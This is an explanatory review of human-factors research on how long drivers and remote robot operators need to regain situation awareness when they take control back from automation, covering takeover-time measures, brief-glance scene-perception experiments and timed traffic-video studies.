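# How long people need to understand a scene when they take control from automation

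## What happens when a person takes over from automation

A person may have to take control of an automated car or mobile robot when it reaches a limit, for example when lane markings disappear, low sun blinds a camera, or the software cannot classify an object. Researchers call this a takeover. Most takeover experiments have timed how soon the person acts. It is harder to measure how soon the person understands the scene well enough to act correctly, and that time depends partly on how much of the scene the person already knew.

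Suppose a driver is reading messages on her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway. The car sounds a tone and she looks up. She knows which road she is on, where she is going, and that traffic was heavy a minute ago. But she has missed the last half-minute, so she does not know where the other vehicles are now or why the car can no longer drive itself.

Suppose the same failure happens to a robot indoors. The robot has stopped in the middle of a room, and an operator in another city opens its camera feed. He has never seen the room, and he does not know what is behind the robot, whether the object on the floor was there earlier, or what the robot was doing when it stopped. Nothing is about to hit him, but he has far more to find out than the driver does.

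### Situation awareness

Both people do not have enough situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined the term in the late 1980s, and Pew uses her definition in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness* (1994) when pressed for a single sentence. Her definition has three levels, which are unrelated to the levels of automation described later.

Level 1 is perceiving what is in the scene. The driver sees brake lights ahead and a van in the next lane; the operator sees a bed, a lamp and a dark line across the floor. Level 2 is understanding what these things mean together. The driver understands that the cars ahead have stopped and the van blocks the way round them. The operator understands that the dark line is the lamp's cable and that it runs under the robot's wheel. Level 3 is anticipating what will happen next. The driver expects the van to be past in two seconds,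 and the operator expects the lamp to fall if the robot turns on the spot.

Endsley's own chapters in the same 1994 proceedings add two points relevant to time. A novice may perceive as much as an expert and still fail to put it together. Awareness also builds up over time, because a person needs to know how some things are changing, which takes time to observe; a single still picture can show a van but not its speed.

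Pew separates the process of gaining awareness from the awareness that results. The process takes effort and competes with whatever else the person is doing. He proposes two standards for judging the result. The ideal is everything that experts with plenty of time would say the person should know. The achievable ideal is the part of this that a person with ordinary mental limits could get from the available information. For an operator who sees a room through one camera, the second standard may fall well short of the first, and looking longer will not close the gap unless the camera moves.

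Pew borrows a theory of reading to explain why people understand some events faster than others. They interpret an event quickly if it fits the situation they are already thinking about, and slowly if they must retrieve the relevant knowledge from long-term memory. But the quick interpretation can be wrong. A Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit took off without setting the flaps after their checklist was interrupted. They had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and when the aircraft flew badly they took windshear to be the cause and responded to that. The aircraft crashed. An operator who has not been following the scene has few expectations about it, so he is less likely to make this mistake, but he also has little to help him interpret the scene quickly.

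### Out of the loop

People who hand a task to a machine tend to lose track of it, which is usually called being "out of the loop". The loop is the engineer's control loop, in which someone senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer could direct the planes and leave the human controller out. In experiments around 1980, pilots who had not been flying by hand noticed changes in the aircraft's handling later, and recovered less well, than pilots who had.

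Merat and colleagues credit Endsley and Kiris, in 1995, and Kaber and Endsley, in 1997, with formalising the idea. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then had the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to reach decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which the person stops working out the problem and only watches the answers appear. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a consequence that she calls the automation conundrum. The more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is happening, and the less likely they are to manage a takeover on the rare occasion when one is needed.

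By 2018, researchers on driving were using "out of the loop" in several senses. Some meant that the driver's hands were off the wheel, others that the driver was not paying attention to the road. Merat and colleagues, a working group from universities, government bodies and carmakers on three continents, found that they disagreed about what "the loop" was. They settled on definitions in which a driver who has physical control of the car and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even if she is steering.

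By that definition, a driver who has taken hold of the wheel but is still working out why the traffic has stopped is not yet back in the loop, because monitoring includes understanding how the situation will develop. The group treats the three states as regions of a continuum, which seems right because getting back in the loop takes seconds.

They also divide driving into control tasks that run at different speeds. Keeping the car in its lane takes moment-to-moment corrections. Planning a lane change or getting through a junction takes seconds to minutes, and choosing a route takes minutes to hours. A driver taking back control might well recover the ability to stay in lane before the ability to plan a lane change or get through a junction.

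### Levels of automation and kinds of remote operation

How far out of the loop a person may be depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels numbered 0 to 5, of which Levels 2, 3 and 4 are relevant here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver should stay on the loop, watching the road and ready to step in at once. At Level 3, the driver is out of the loop by design and may stop watching, but must take over on receiving a takeover request, the signal that control is about to pass back. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a mapped district or fair weather, and comes to a safe stop if it cannot continue. A Level 4 vehicle may have no driver on board, in which case the person who helps it does so from elsewhere.

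That help takes two main forms, remote driving and remote assistance. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) follows SAE's definitions in distinguishing them. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time from elsewhere, and may take over for one difficult stretch and then hand the task back. A remote assistant supplies information or advice while the vehicle's own system keeps control. The assistant might identify an object, interpret another road user's hand gesture or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed.

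Shi and colleagues found that writers use terms inconsistently, giving different tasks the same name or one task several names. Some writers also add a category of "remote intervention" for actions such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a waiting vehicle. The times reported in studies of "teleoperation" may therefore be for quite different jobs.

The two forms of help also call for different amounts of understanding. Endsley limits situation awareness to the part of the environment that is relevant to the task. An assistant who must say whether the thing in the road is a plastic bag or a rock needs to understand one object. A remote driver needs to understand the whole moving scene, and has to do so through cameras, with their delays and narrow views. Approving a manoeuvre can require nearly as much understanding as driving, because an assistant who approves a turn has to notice the same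 cyclist a driver would.

### The clocks of a takeover

A takeover is a series of events, and a researcher can measure the time to any of them. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a sequence in which the driver perceives the signal, processes it and chooses a response, moves their hands and feet, and finally acts. The table lists five times worth distinguishing, in their usual order. All of them start at the takeover request or, if there is none, at the critical event.

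| Clock | It stops when | How researchers get the time |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes return | The person looks at the road or the camera picture | Eye tracker, or video of the face |
| Hands return | The hands reach the wheel or other controls | Video or touch sensors |
| First action | The person brakes, steers or presses a button | Signals from the controls |
| Scene understood | The person knows what is happening and what is likely to follow | Questions, or inference from gaze and behaviour |
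| Control steady | Speed and steering settle to what is normal for that person | Signals from the vehicle |

In the research literature, "takeover time" means the third clock, but usage varies. Zhang and colleagues, who collected 129 studies of it, had to set aside 18 reports that defined it differently or did not make clear how they had measured it. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports that average takeover times in the studies Zhang's team kept range from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s.

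A short takeover time does not show that a driver has looked at the road. In the test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers switched the automation off by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 s, which a person can do without having looked up. The researchers therefore coded separately when drivers put their hands on the wheel, looked at the display, looked forward, deactivated the automation and started to steer. They also point out that takeover time has not been found to predict how well people drive afterwards. A driver who takes over slowly may respond quickly and well once in control.

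The fourth clock, which times understanding, is the hardest to work with because no sensor detects understanding and it can come before or after the driver acts. One driver brakes at the sound of the tone and works out the reason while the car slows. Another looks for three seconds and understands the scene before acting, and so has a longer takeover time than the first.

At 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m every second. If a stationary car blocks the lane and the time budget, the time between the takeover request and the collision, is 7 s, the driver has 196 m in which to stop. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², takes 49 m, so she has 5.25 s to look up, find the controls and understand that the lane is blocked. If she brakes one second later than that, she has 21 m left and hits the car at about 21 m/s, or 76 km/h. Gentler braking at 4 m/s² takes 98 m and leaves her 3.5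 s before she has to brake.

A robot that is standing still covers no distance while its operator looks around, so studying the scene for twenty seconds only delays the task by twenty seconds. The operator needs to understand the scene more quickly once the robot moves, or if the stopped machine is a car in a live traffic lane.

### Measuring whether someone understands

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so every figure for the fourth clock depends on a method of inferring it. In the best-known method, the experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks what was there, what it meant and what was about to happen, then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), includes questions at all three levels and covers so much of the scene that people cannot prepare for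 it.

Asking questions while the task continues avoids the interruption. But Endsley objects that these questions add work at the busiest moments and direct people's attention. Answer times are also hard to interpret, because the person is doing two tasks at once.

Self-rating is the easiest method to use. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which Taylor developed at Britain's RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine, asks people to rate their understanding (U), the demand on their attention (D) and the attention they had to give (S). Taylor and Selcon, writing in the 1994 proceedings, propose combining the ratings as U − (D − S), which lowers the score when demand exceeds the attention available. Endsley objects that people cannot rate their ignorance of things they never noticed. She suspects that such scores mostly measure confidence, and cites a reanalysis of one air-combat evaluation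 in which pilots' ratings after a trial closely matched how well the trial had gone. Her objection is especially serious for someone who takes over without having followed the scene, because they don't know what is in the room beyond what the picture shows.

Eye tracking records where people look without asking them questions or interrupting them, but it doesn't show whether they took anything in or noticed something at the edge of their vision.

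The sharpest dispute is over the freeze test. People have to answer from memory once the screen goes blank, but a driver may handle a car well using information that she reads off the road as she needs it and never stores. De Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*. They had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the participants wrote down the state of the dials. Their answers were poor and were only weakly related to how well they did the task. A score based on whether they had looked at a dial while its pointer was crossing the threshold was much more strongly related to each person's performance, with a correlation of 0.78.

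This is good evidence that recall of instrument readings is a weak measure for a monitoring task. It is weaker evidence that gaze can replace questions in general. Someone who looks at a dial during a crossing has done most of what the task demands, but someone can look at a cable on the floor without understanding that it is caught under a wheel. Endsley reported two studies in which freezing did not disturb people's behaviour and memory did not limit their answers. Taylor and Selcon raise the more basic concern that the reasoning can become circular. Because awareness involves memory, researchers measure it by recall, and then treat good recall as proof of good awareness.

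Such scores do not directly measure safe control. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) examined the concern that situation awareness, often assumed to cause good performance, may not capture the mental processes that produce it. A meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. With only a moderate association, some people could describe a scene correctly and still steer badly, or steer around an obstacle they could not have described.

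## Brief-glance experiments: what people see in a fraction of a second

The shortest published times for understanding a scene come from vision laboratories and are well under a second. How far they apply to a driver taking over from automation depends on what participants saw and what they were asked. This matters to takeover designers because, if a driver can tell what she is looking at after a fifth of a second, a time budget of several seconds seems generous.

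Most of the experiments follow the same procedure. A person looks at a cross in the middle of a screen. A photograph appears there for some number of milliseconds, and then a mask (a meaningless pattern or another picture) covers it. The person answers a question, such as whether the photograph showed a beach. Without the mask, a trace of the photograph would stay in the visual system for another 200 to 300 ms, and the person could keep using it. The experimenter varies the exposure to find a threshold, the shortest exposure at which people reach a set score.

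### Exposure time and processing time

A threshold measures how long a picture must be shown, which can be much shorter than the time a person takes to understand it. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 ms, without a mask, and asked people to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. Scalp electrodes picked up a signal specific to the photographs without animals about 150 ms after the photograph appeared. The researchers concluded that the visual processing needed for the task takes less than 150 ms. The fastest reliable responses came a little before 300 ms.

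Bacon-Macé and colleagues (2005) added a mask to the animal task in *The time course of visual processing*. Accuracy stopped improving once the delay between the picture and the mask reached 40 to 60 ms, although the brain was still processing the picture well after that.

In *Four common conceptual fallacies in mapping the time course of recognition*, VanRullen (2011) explains the difference between exposure time and processing time with a car factory, which may turn out a car every minute even though each one takes longer than that to build. He also compares exposure to the time a camera's shutter stays open. A longer exposure lets in more light, but a computer may need just as long to analyse a dark photograph as a bright one. Exposure is therefore closer to a measure of how much information a person needs. If one task has a higher exposure threshold than another, the brain doesn't necessarily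 take longer over it.

### The 13-millisecond claim

The psychologist Mary Potter showed people pictures in rapid sequence, so each one masked the one before. In her early experiments, people who knew what to look for, such as a picnic, could find it at 125 ms per picture. Potter, Wyble and colleagues tested much shorter exposures in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (2013).

Thirty-two people watched sequences of six new photographs, each shown for 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms. Half read a short description, such as "bear catching fish", just before the sequence, and half read it just afterwards. They then reported whether a matching picture had appeared. Both groups did better than chance at every exposure, even 13 ms, and a second experiment with twelve pictures per sequence gave the same result. In the six-picture experiment, reading the description first helped considerably at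 80 ms but not at 13 ms. When people reported a match, they could also pick the picture they had seen from two that fitted the description 73% of the time, compared with 52%, close to guessing, when they had missed it.

This result challenged theories in which recognition requires signals to travel up through the brain's visual areas and back, which takes perhaps 50 ms. Critics suspected that the masks were too weak, because many photographs contain stretches of plain sky that do little to wipe out the previous picture. Another team repeated the six-picture experiment with photographs as masks and confirmed the result. They then tested a new group of 16 people using masks made of dense coloured lines. That group did no better than chance when pictures were shown for 13 or 27 ms, but still detected them at 53 ms.

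The line masks are good evidence that 13 ms was too low. The correction makes little difference to a takeover, since a car at 28 m/s covers about 1.1 m in the 40 ms between the two figures. A more important problem is that "better than chance" is a weak standard, because a group's accuracy can be clearly above chance statistically and still be far too low for safe driving.

### Scene gist

People get a general sense of a scene from one such look, which researchers call scene gist. They have never agreed on what it includes, but one way to study it is to measure which properties people can judge with the least exposure. *The Briefest of Glances* (Greene and Oliva, 2009) compared judgements of a scene's basic category, such as forest or street, with judgements of global properties, such as how open it is or how easily someone could move through it. People reached 75% correct at exposures between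 19 and 67 ms, depending on the question, and stopped improving at about 100 ms. The global properties needed less exposure than the categories. On this evidence, an operator who opens a robot's camera feed needs a shorter look to tell that there is clear floor ahead than to tell that the room is a bedroom.

But the order is not fixed. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012) reports that people picked out animals sooner than kinds of scene in an experiment that timed eye movements. In *Actions at a glance*, Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) asked 30 viewers to describe photographs of people doing things. Viewers had an even chance of correctly describing an action at 61 ms, an object at 68 ms and the setting at 84 ms. These figures are for loose descriptions such as "sitting" or "inside". Viewers needed about 100 ms to recognise a specific action, such as making pottery.

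Reger's team adapted their method from *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?* (Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues, 2007). In that experiment, 22 students looked at 90 grey photographs from the web and typed whatever they had seen. Each photograph appeared for between 27 and 500 ms and was followed by a mask. Nobody told the students what to look for, which makes this the gist experiment most like coming to a scene with no prior information. Five other people then checked the 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes.

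| Exposure | What people could typically report |
|---|---|
| 27 to 40 ms | Light and dark areas, simple shapes, sometimes a vague impression of a person or animal |
| 53 to 67 ms | That the scene was outdoors; some objects |
| 67 to 80 ms | The kind of place, such as a street or an office |
| 107 ms | People, sports and social activity, and most kinds of place, about as well as at 500 ms |
| 500 ms | Dogs, cats, birds, cars, furniture and bridges, more reliably than at 107 ms |

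Fei-Fei and colleagues suggest using "gist" for whatever a person perceives in a given viewing time, most naturally a single fixation (the pause between two eye movements), which they estimated at 107 ms. Gist in this sense is rich but contains errors. People tended to mistake indoor scenes for outdoor ones at short exposures, and still did at 107 ms. A longer look helped a great deal in cluttered scenes. The scoring also overstates how much people saw at short exposures, because the researchers measured each description of a picture against the best one anyone gave for that picture. A viewer at 107 ms could therefore score as well as one at 500 ms even though both had missed the same things.

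People may also get less of the gist from an operator's screen than from a photograph. *Web pages* (2018), a paper on what people see in a single fixation on a web page, warns against applying findings on natural scenes to designed displays, which often contain text that nobody can read at a glance. An operator's screen might have four camera pictures, a map and a line of status text.

### Glimpses of road hazards

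In the experiment closest to a takeover, participants watched moving scenes and had to decide how to respond. For *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (2020), Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues collected about 500 eight-second dashcam clips. About half led to a collision or near miss, with hazards such as moose running into the road, lorries toppling over and sheets of ice flying off car roofs. The other half showed similar roads without a hazard.

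*Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* (MIT News) reports that the 49 participants sat before a large screen with a toy steering wheel and pedals and watched 200 clips in each of two tests. Each snippet of video came between two bursts of visual noise. In the first test, participants pressed the brake if they had seen a hazard and the accelerator if they had not. The first snippet lasted 750 ms. The next was slightly shorter after a correct answer and slightly longer after a wrong one, within a range of 33 ms to one second.

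The second test used only clips in which the correct response was to swerve left or right. Each snippet ended on the frame where the driver who was filming began to react, and the participant turned the wheel to show which way to swerve. Wolfe points out that to choose correctly, a person has to notice more than the hazard, for instance that there is a hard shoulder on one side and a car on the other.

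| Viewers | Viewing time to detect a hazard | Viewing time to choose a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| Aged 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

The younger group needed 168 ms more viewing time to choose a direction than to detect the hazard, and the older group needed 202 ms more. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that people take in such a scene as a whole, without searching it item by item, which is a reasonable reading of such short exposures. The age difference is large, and a time budget based on tests of young drivers would be too short for older ones.

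These thresholds are viewing times, not the reaction times suggested by the news report's headline. The experiments didn't measure how long participants took to look up or turn the wheel. Participants also still made mistakes at these thresholds, because a procedure that lengthens the clip after every error settles at a length where people still make some. The second test offered only two answers, so participants who guessed would be right about half the time. A driver can also brake, brake and steer, or carry on, and sometimes carrying on is safest.

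Participants in the first test were expecting trouble because half the clips contained a hazard, far more than anyone meets in ordinary driving. A driver who has just heard a takeover request is expecting trouble too, so in this respect the test was more realistic than it looks.

### What people miss in a glance

Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that people who glanced at traffic scenes missed pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, especially when the scene was crowded. Their explanation is that objects compete for limited processing early in perception, and large objects tend to be processed at the expense of small ones. Guidi and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist*, blurred clips from Wolfe's collection and found that blur increased the necessary viewing time more for people and animals in the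 road than for vehicles. A remote operator who watches compressed video may have the same difficulty.

Speed is hard to judge because so little changes during a glance. Suppose a van is 40 m behind and closing at 5 m/s. In 220 ms it comes 1.1 m nearer, and its image grows by about 3%. The driver has to watch it for longer to know whether she can pull out in front of it. Exact distances are a similar problem, and none of the gist experiments tested them. "There is a lamp near the robot" would count as a good description of a room, but the operator needs to know whether the lamp is 10 cm or 40 cm from the wheel.

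People also miss changes, even big ones, if something interrupts their view. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark demonstrated this effect, called change blindness, in 1997 by alternating two versions of a photograph with a brief blank between them. Fei-Fei and colleagues, who cite the work, think people probably overlook changes in the parts of a scene that have little to do with its overall meaning. Looking at a phone interrupts the view for much longer than a blank screen. When the driver looks up again, the road still has the same gist, and a car that has moved into her blind spot since her last look will not stand out as a change. The remote operator has no earlier view to compare with, so he cannot notice that anything has changed.

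The operator also can't see why the robot stopped unless the cause is in the picture. If the cable has caught on a rear wheel and the camera faces forwards, he could grasp the gist of the room perfectly and still give the wrong command.

### From a glance to taking control

If people grasp a road scene in a fifth of a second, a driver might be ready to take control almost as soon as she looks up. This is most plausible in a simple emergency, where a stationary lorry fills the lane, she is looking straight at it, and the correct response is to brake. Wolfe's thresholds suggest that she would need only a small part of a seven-second time budget to see enough to start braking.

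Wolfe allows a couple of hundred milliseconds for the car to raise the alarm and a few hundred more for the driver to move her eyes and head before she can take in the scene. If these delays are 200 and 300 ms, an older driver who needs 605 ms to choose a direction has seen enough after about 1.1 s. By then the car has travelled 31 m, and she has not yet moved the wheel. According to MIT News, drivers who are already watching the road take about 1.5 s to avoid a hazard after first detecting it.

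The argument is weaker when the driver has to find out what the problem is. In most of these experiments, people knew the question before they saw the picture, such as "is there an animal?", "is there a hazard?" or "left or right?" Whether something counts as a hazard also depends on its surroundings. Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026), in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization*, give the example of a moose, which matters to a driver only if it is near the road. An operator who joins a stopped robot has to work out which objects in view matter, if any.

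The experimenters also put the picture where people were already looking, but drivers on the road have to look in the right place themselves. *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* reports that drivers distracted by a second visual task had never looked at about two-thirds of the hazards they missed.

A driver who looks up after a hazard has appeared may have missed the clues that would have helped them anticipate it. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, asked 24 drivers to click on the spot where they expected a hazard to appear. Their clicks converged most sharply between 2 s and 0.5 s before the hazard began, which suggests that most of the clues to its location appear in that period.

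Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues (2017) had earlier tested anticipation directly in *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye*. They showed people very short clips of Boston roads and asked them to choose the still picture that came next. People began to predict correctly from very brief clips and improved as they saw more video. The researchers concluded that comprehension of the road starts within the first 100 ms, but that looking at the road for 100 ms is not enough for safe driving. The brief-glance thresholds are therefore best read as a minimum. People need to watch for longer to find out where every vehicle is and how fast it is moving, and other experimenters have tested viewing times of 1 to 20 s.

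## Timed-video experiments: how long it takes to reconstruct a traffic scene

A driver who takes over on a motorway needs to know how many cars are near her, where they are and whether they are gaining on her. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how this knowledge builds up by varying how long people watched traffic before rebuilding the scene from memory.

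Thirty-four people aged 20 to 31, all from an engineering university, each watched 24 animated clips on a desktop monitor. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 s. In every clip the viewer's own car travelled at 28 m/s in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around it. Mirrors in the picture showed the traffic behind. After each clip, participants placed cars on a top-down view of the road where they thought the cars had been. They also marked each car as slower than their own, faster, or the same speed. They had no time limit, and afterwards they saw their version beside the correct one.

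Each final scene had two video versions, one starting earlier than the other. Half the participants saw the longer version and half the shorter, so the researchers could compare a long and a short look at the same arrangement of cars.

### Scoring the rebuilt scene

The simplest score was the difference between the number of cars a participant placed and the number actually present. To score positions, a program first had to work out which placed car stood for which real one. It tried every possible matching and kept the one with the smallest total distance:

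Total distance error = smallest possible sum of √(Δx² + Δy²)

Δx is the sideways distance between a placed car and the real car it was matched with, and Δy is the distance between them along the road. The speed score used the same matching. It counted slower as −1, equal as 0 and faster as +1, then added up the differences between the answers and the correct values, so calling a slower car "faster" added two points to the score. A fourth score compared the shape of the outline formed by joining the placed cars with the shape of the correct outline. It ignores scale, which is useful because people tend to underestimate distances in computer animations.

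Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the distance score gives too little weight to lane errors. The lanes were 3.5 m wide, so putting a car in the wrong lane added only 3.5 m to the error, while putting it in the right lane but 10 m too far back added 10 m. For a driver about to change lanes, the wrong lane is a much worse mistake. When the researchers looked at sideways error alone, it fell between 1 and 3 s and did not improve after that.

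### Layout levels off before speed

| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time beyond which they did not clearly improve |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 s |
| Number of cars and overall shape of the layout | 7 s |
| Distances | 12 s |
| Relative speeds | Still improving at 20 s |

Speed takes longer to judge because a viewer has to find each of the six cars and then keep watching it, or come back to it, to see how the gap has changed. The speed differences were also small, since the other cars travelled at the same speed as the viewer's car or 1.25 or 2.5 m/s faster or slower. A car closing at 1.25 m/s comes only 3.75 m closer in 3 s, but 25 m closer in 20 s. People would presumably notice a car closing at 10 m/s much sooner, so 20 s should not be taken as the time needed to spot a dangerous car.

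The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Between 2 and 4 s into a clip, participants divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. From 7 s onwards, they looked more at the road and less often at the mirrors. Lu and colleagues think people first worked out where the cars were and then followed individual ones. That is plausible, but the tracker gave usable data for only 21 people and could not show which car someone was looking at.

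"Levelled off" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between results for longer clips, such as those lasting 7 and 20 seconds. With 32 people in the analysis, they could have missed a small improvement. Levelling off also doesn't mean that people got the scene right. In a later experiment with the same task, participants were wrong by an average of 1.1 cars when there were usually five to place.

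Participants' feeling that they had had enough time kept increasing with video length, up to 20 s. But those who felt short of time did not reliably do worse, which supports Endsley's doubts about asking people to rate their own awareness.

### Clips that end just before a crash

In the first experiment, nothing dangerous happened and participants had no decisions to make. A hazard might help people remember a scene by giving it a meaning, much as chess players remember real positions better than random ones. But it might also hold their attention so strongly that they miss everything else. Psychologists call this "weapon focus", after witnesses who look only at a weapon.

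Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, tested this with 32 students. In 16 of the 28 clips, a car in the viewer's lane braked to a standstill. The clip ended when that car was about 20 m ahead, too close for the viewer's car to avoid it by braking from 100 km/h. Participants then had 5 s to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking only and not taking over. After that, they rebuilt the scene as before.

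Weapon focus appeared only in the shortest clips. At the end of the 1-second clips, 48% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was no hazard, compared with 10% when there was one. Participants also placed the cars less accurately after 1-second clips with a hazard than after those without one. In clips of 3 s or more, the hazard did not greatly affect how well participants rebuilt the scene.

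After watching 3 to 9 s of video, participants made the right decision about 95% of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75 to 80% of the time when there was one. Most of the mistakes were cautious. For example, when the left lane was the only way out, participants swerved left 99 times, braked 23 times and never swerved right. Longer clips did not improve these decisions, but that may be because the researchers had the cars that blocked an escape route move into position only near the end. People who had watched for 9 s therefore had little more useful information than people who had watched for 3 s.

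People who placed the cars more accurately were no better at deciding what to do, but those who judged speeds more accurately tended to decide better. The correlation between speed error and correct decisions was −0.43, which missed the researchers' strict significance threshold. If the correlation holds up, awareness of speed, which takes longest to build, also matters most for the decision.

Participants sometimes also made the correct choice without being able to recall the reason for it. In 31% of the cases where they correctly swerved right, they did not then place a car close by in the left lane, even though a car there made swerving left unsafe. Lu and colleagues suggest that some had noticed the car but were unsure where to put it in the view from above.

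### Warning time and hidden hazards

In another group of experiments, researchers put people in a driving simulator and score whether they look towards a latent hazard, a place from which danger may emerge. For example, a lorry parked beside a pedestrian crossing could be hiding someone about to step out. A driver who glances at the edge of the lorry has probably understood this, so scoring glances comes closer to measuring comprehension than counting cars does.

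Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, compared drivers who were in control throughout with drivers who had to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 s before a latent hazard. While the car drove itself, the second group did another task for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. Drivers who had stayed in control detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had only 4 s. Drivers who took over needed at least 8 s to detect hazards as well as those who had been driving throughout.

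Lu and colleagues cite similar results from Vlakveld and colleagues (2018), who gave 50 drivers either 4 or 6 s after a takeover request. The drivers played a game on a tablet until the request. Those with 4 s looked at 29% of the latent hazards on average, and those with 6 s looked at 47%.

Drivers did much better with 6 s in *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, a simulator study by Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020). The 21 drivers looked at 92 to 96% of the hazards, whether they had been playing solitaire, reading, having a mock phone conversation or doing nothing. The researchers concluded that 6 s was enough. But the takeover request came with a picture of the upcoming hazard, so the drivers knew what to look for, and some hazards, such as a roundabout and a construction zone, were hard to miss. Nobody drove manually throughout for comparison, so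 the experiment cannot show that 6 s brought drivers back to normal.

### Leaving the motorway

A car that cannot drive itself off a motorway can warn the driver well before the exit. Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness*, tested 12 warning times between 6 and 60 s. Thirty-one people took part online from home because the pandemic had closed laboratories. They played a game on their phones until they heard a spoken request to take over, then watched a video of the road and pressed the space bar when they felt ready. The video froze and they answered 12 questions about two cars ahead, their own speed and their turn signal. The questions covered all three of Endsley's levels.

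| Warning time | Average time before pressing the space bar | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 4.5 s | 64% |
| 10 s | 7.2 s | 63% |
| 16 s | 11.0 s | 84% |
| 30 s | 17.0 s | 75% |
| 60 s | 26.8 s | 67% |

After adjusting for practice and for how close the car was to the exit, Tan and Zhang concluded that awareness levelled off at warning times of 16 to 30 s. The first video experiment found 7 to 12 s, and they attribute the difference to their task being harder. The middle column suggests the two results are closer than they look, because people with a 16-second warning pressed the space bar after 11 s on average and spent some of that time looking up from the phone.

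The scores in the table do not rise steadily, and the peak at 16 s may be partly due to the use of a different stretch of road for each warning time. In the 16-second scene the car was already travelling at the speed limit for the exit, while in the 60-second scene it was 10 mph too fast. Tan and Zhang acknowledge in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, a shorter account of the same experiment, that the different scenes may have affected the results.

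Longer warnings helped most with perception. Correct answers to the perception questions rose from 60% with a 6-second warning to 80% with a 60-second one, while correct answers to the questions about what to do next stayed about the same, at 67% and 66%. Tan and Zhang therefore recommend helping drivers understand the situation as well as giving them more time.

### Why the answers differ

The experimenters timed different abilities. Participants needed 3 s to know which lane the cars were in, about 8 s to look where a pedestrian might appear, and 20 s or more to judge small differences in speed. A single figure for "regaining situation awareness" therefore depends on which ability the researcher measured.

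Participants also had to remember up to six cars while they moved sliders to rebuild the scene, and Lu and colleagues note that people forget positions during such a task. The task may therefore overstate how long a driver needs, since a driver who glances at a parked lorry can look again and doesn't have to memorise where it is.

The reconstruction task also gives every car equal weight, which drivers do not. In *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023) froze a simulator shortly after a takeover request and asked 32 drivers 21 questions. When approaching an accident, the drivers answered 71% of the most important questions correctly and 43% of the least important. When they were approaching roadworks, the figures were 71% and 14%. Most drivers knew nothing about navigation, such as the distance to the next exit.

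When the simulation resumed, however, the drivers' awareness scores did not correlate with how well they took over. The researchers suggest that the scenarios may have been too easy or the group too small. Answering 21 questions about the road may also have taught even the least aware drivers what to look for.

The video experiments may understate the time in other ways. The students in the first experiment were already looking at the screen when the clip began and had no phone to put down. They were also engineering students, who tend to have good spatial skills. Their youth could have made them faster or slower, because young people have better memories but less driving experience. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, point out that the 8-second result came from younger drivers.

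None of the people watching videos had to steer, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gugerty in which people remembered hazardous cars better when controlling the simulated car than when riding as passengers. They also cite one by Mackenzie and Harris in which people detected hazards more slowly while driving than while watching a video.

### No history, but a familiar road

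The students who watched the clips stared at a cross for 5 s and then saw moving traffic around them that they had not seen before. In this respect they were more like a remote operator than a driver who has been sitting in the car for an hour.

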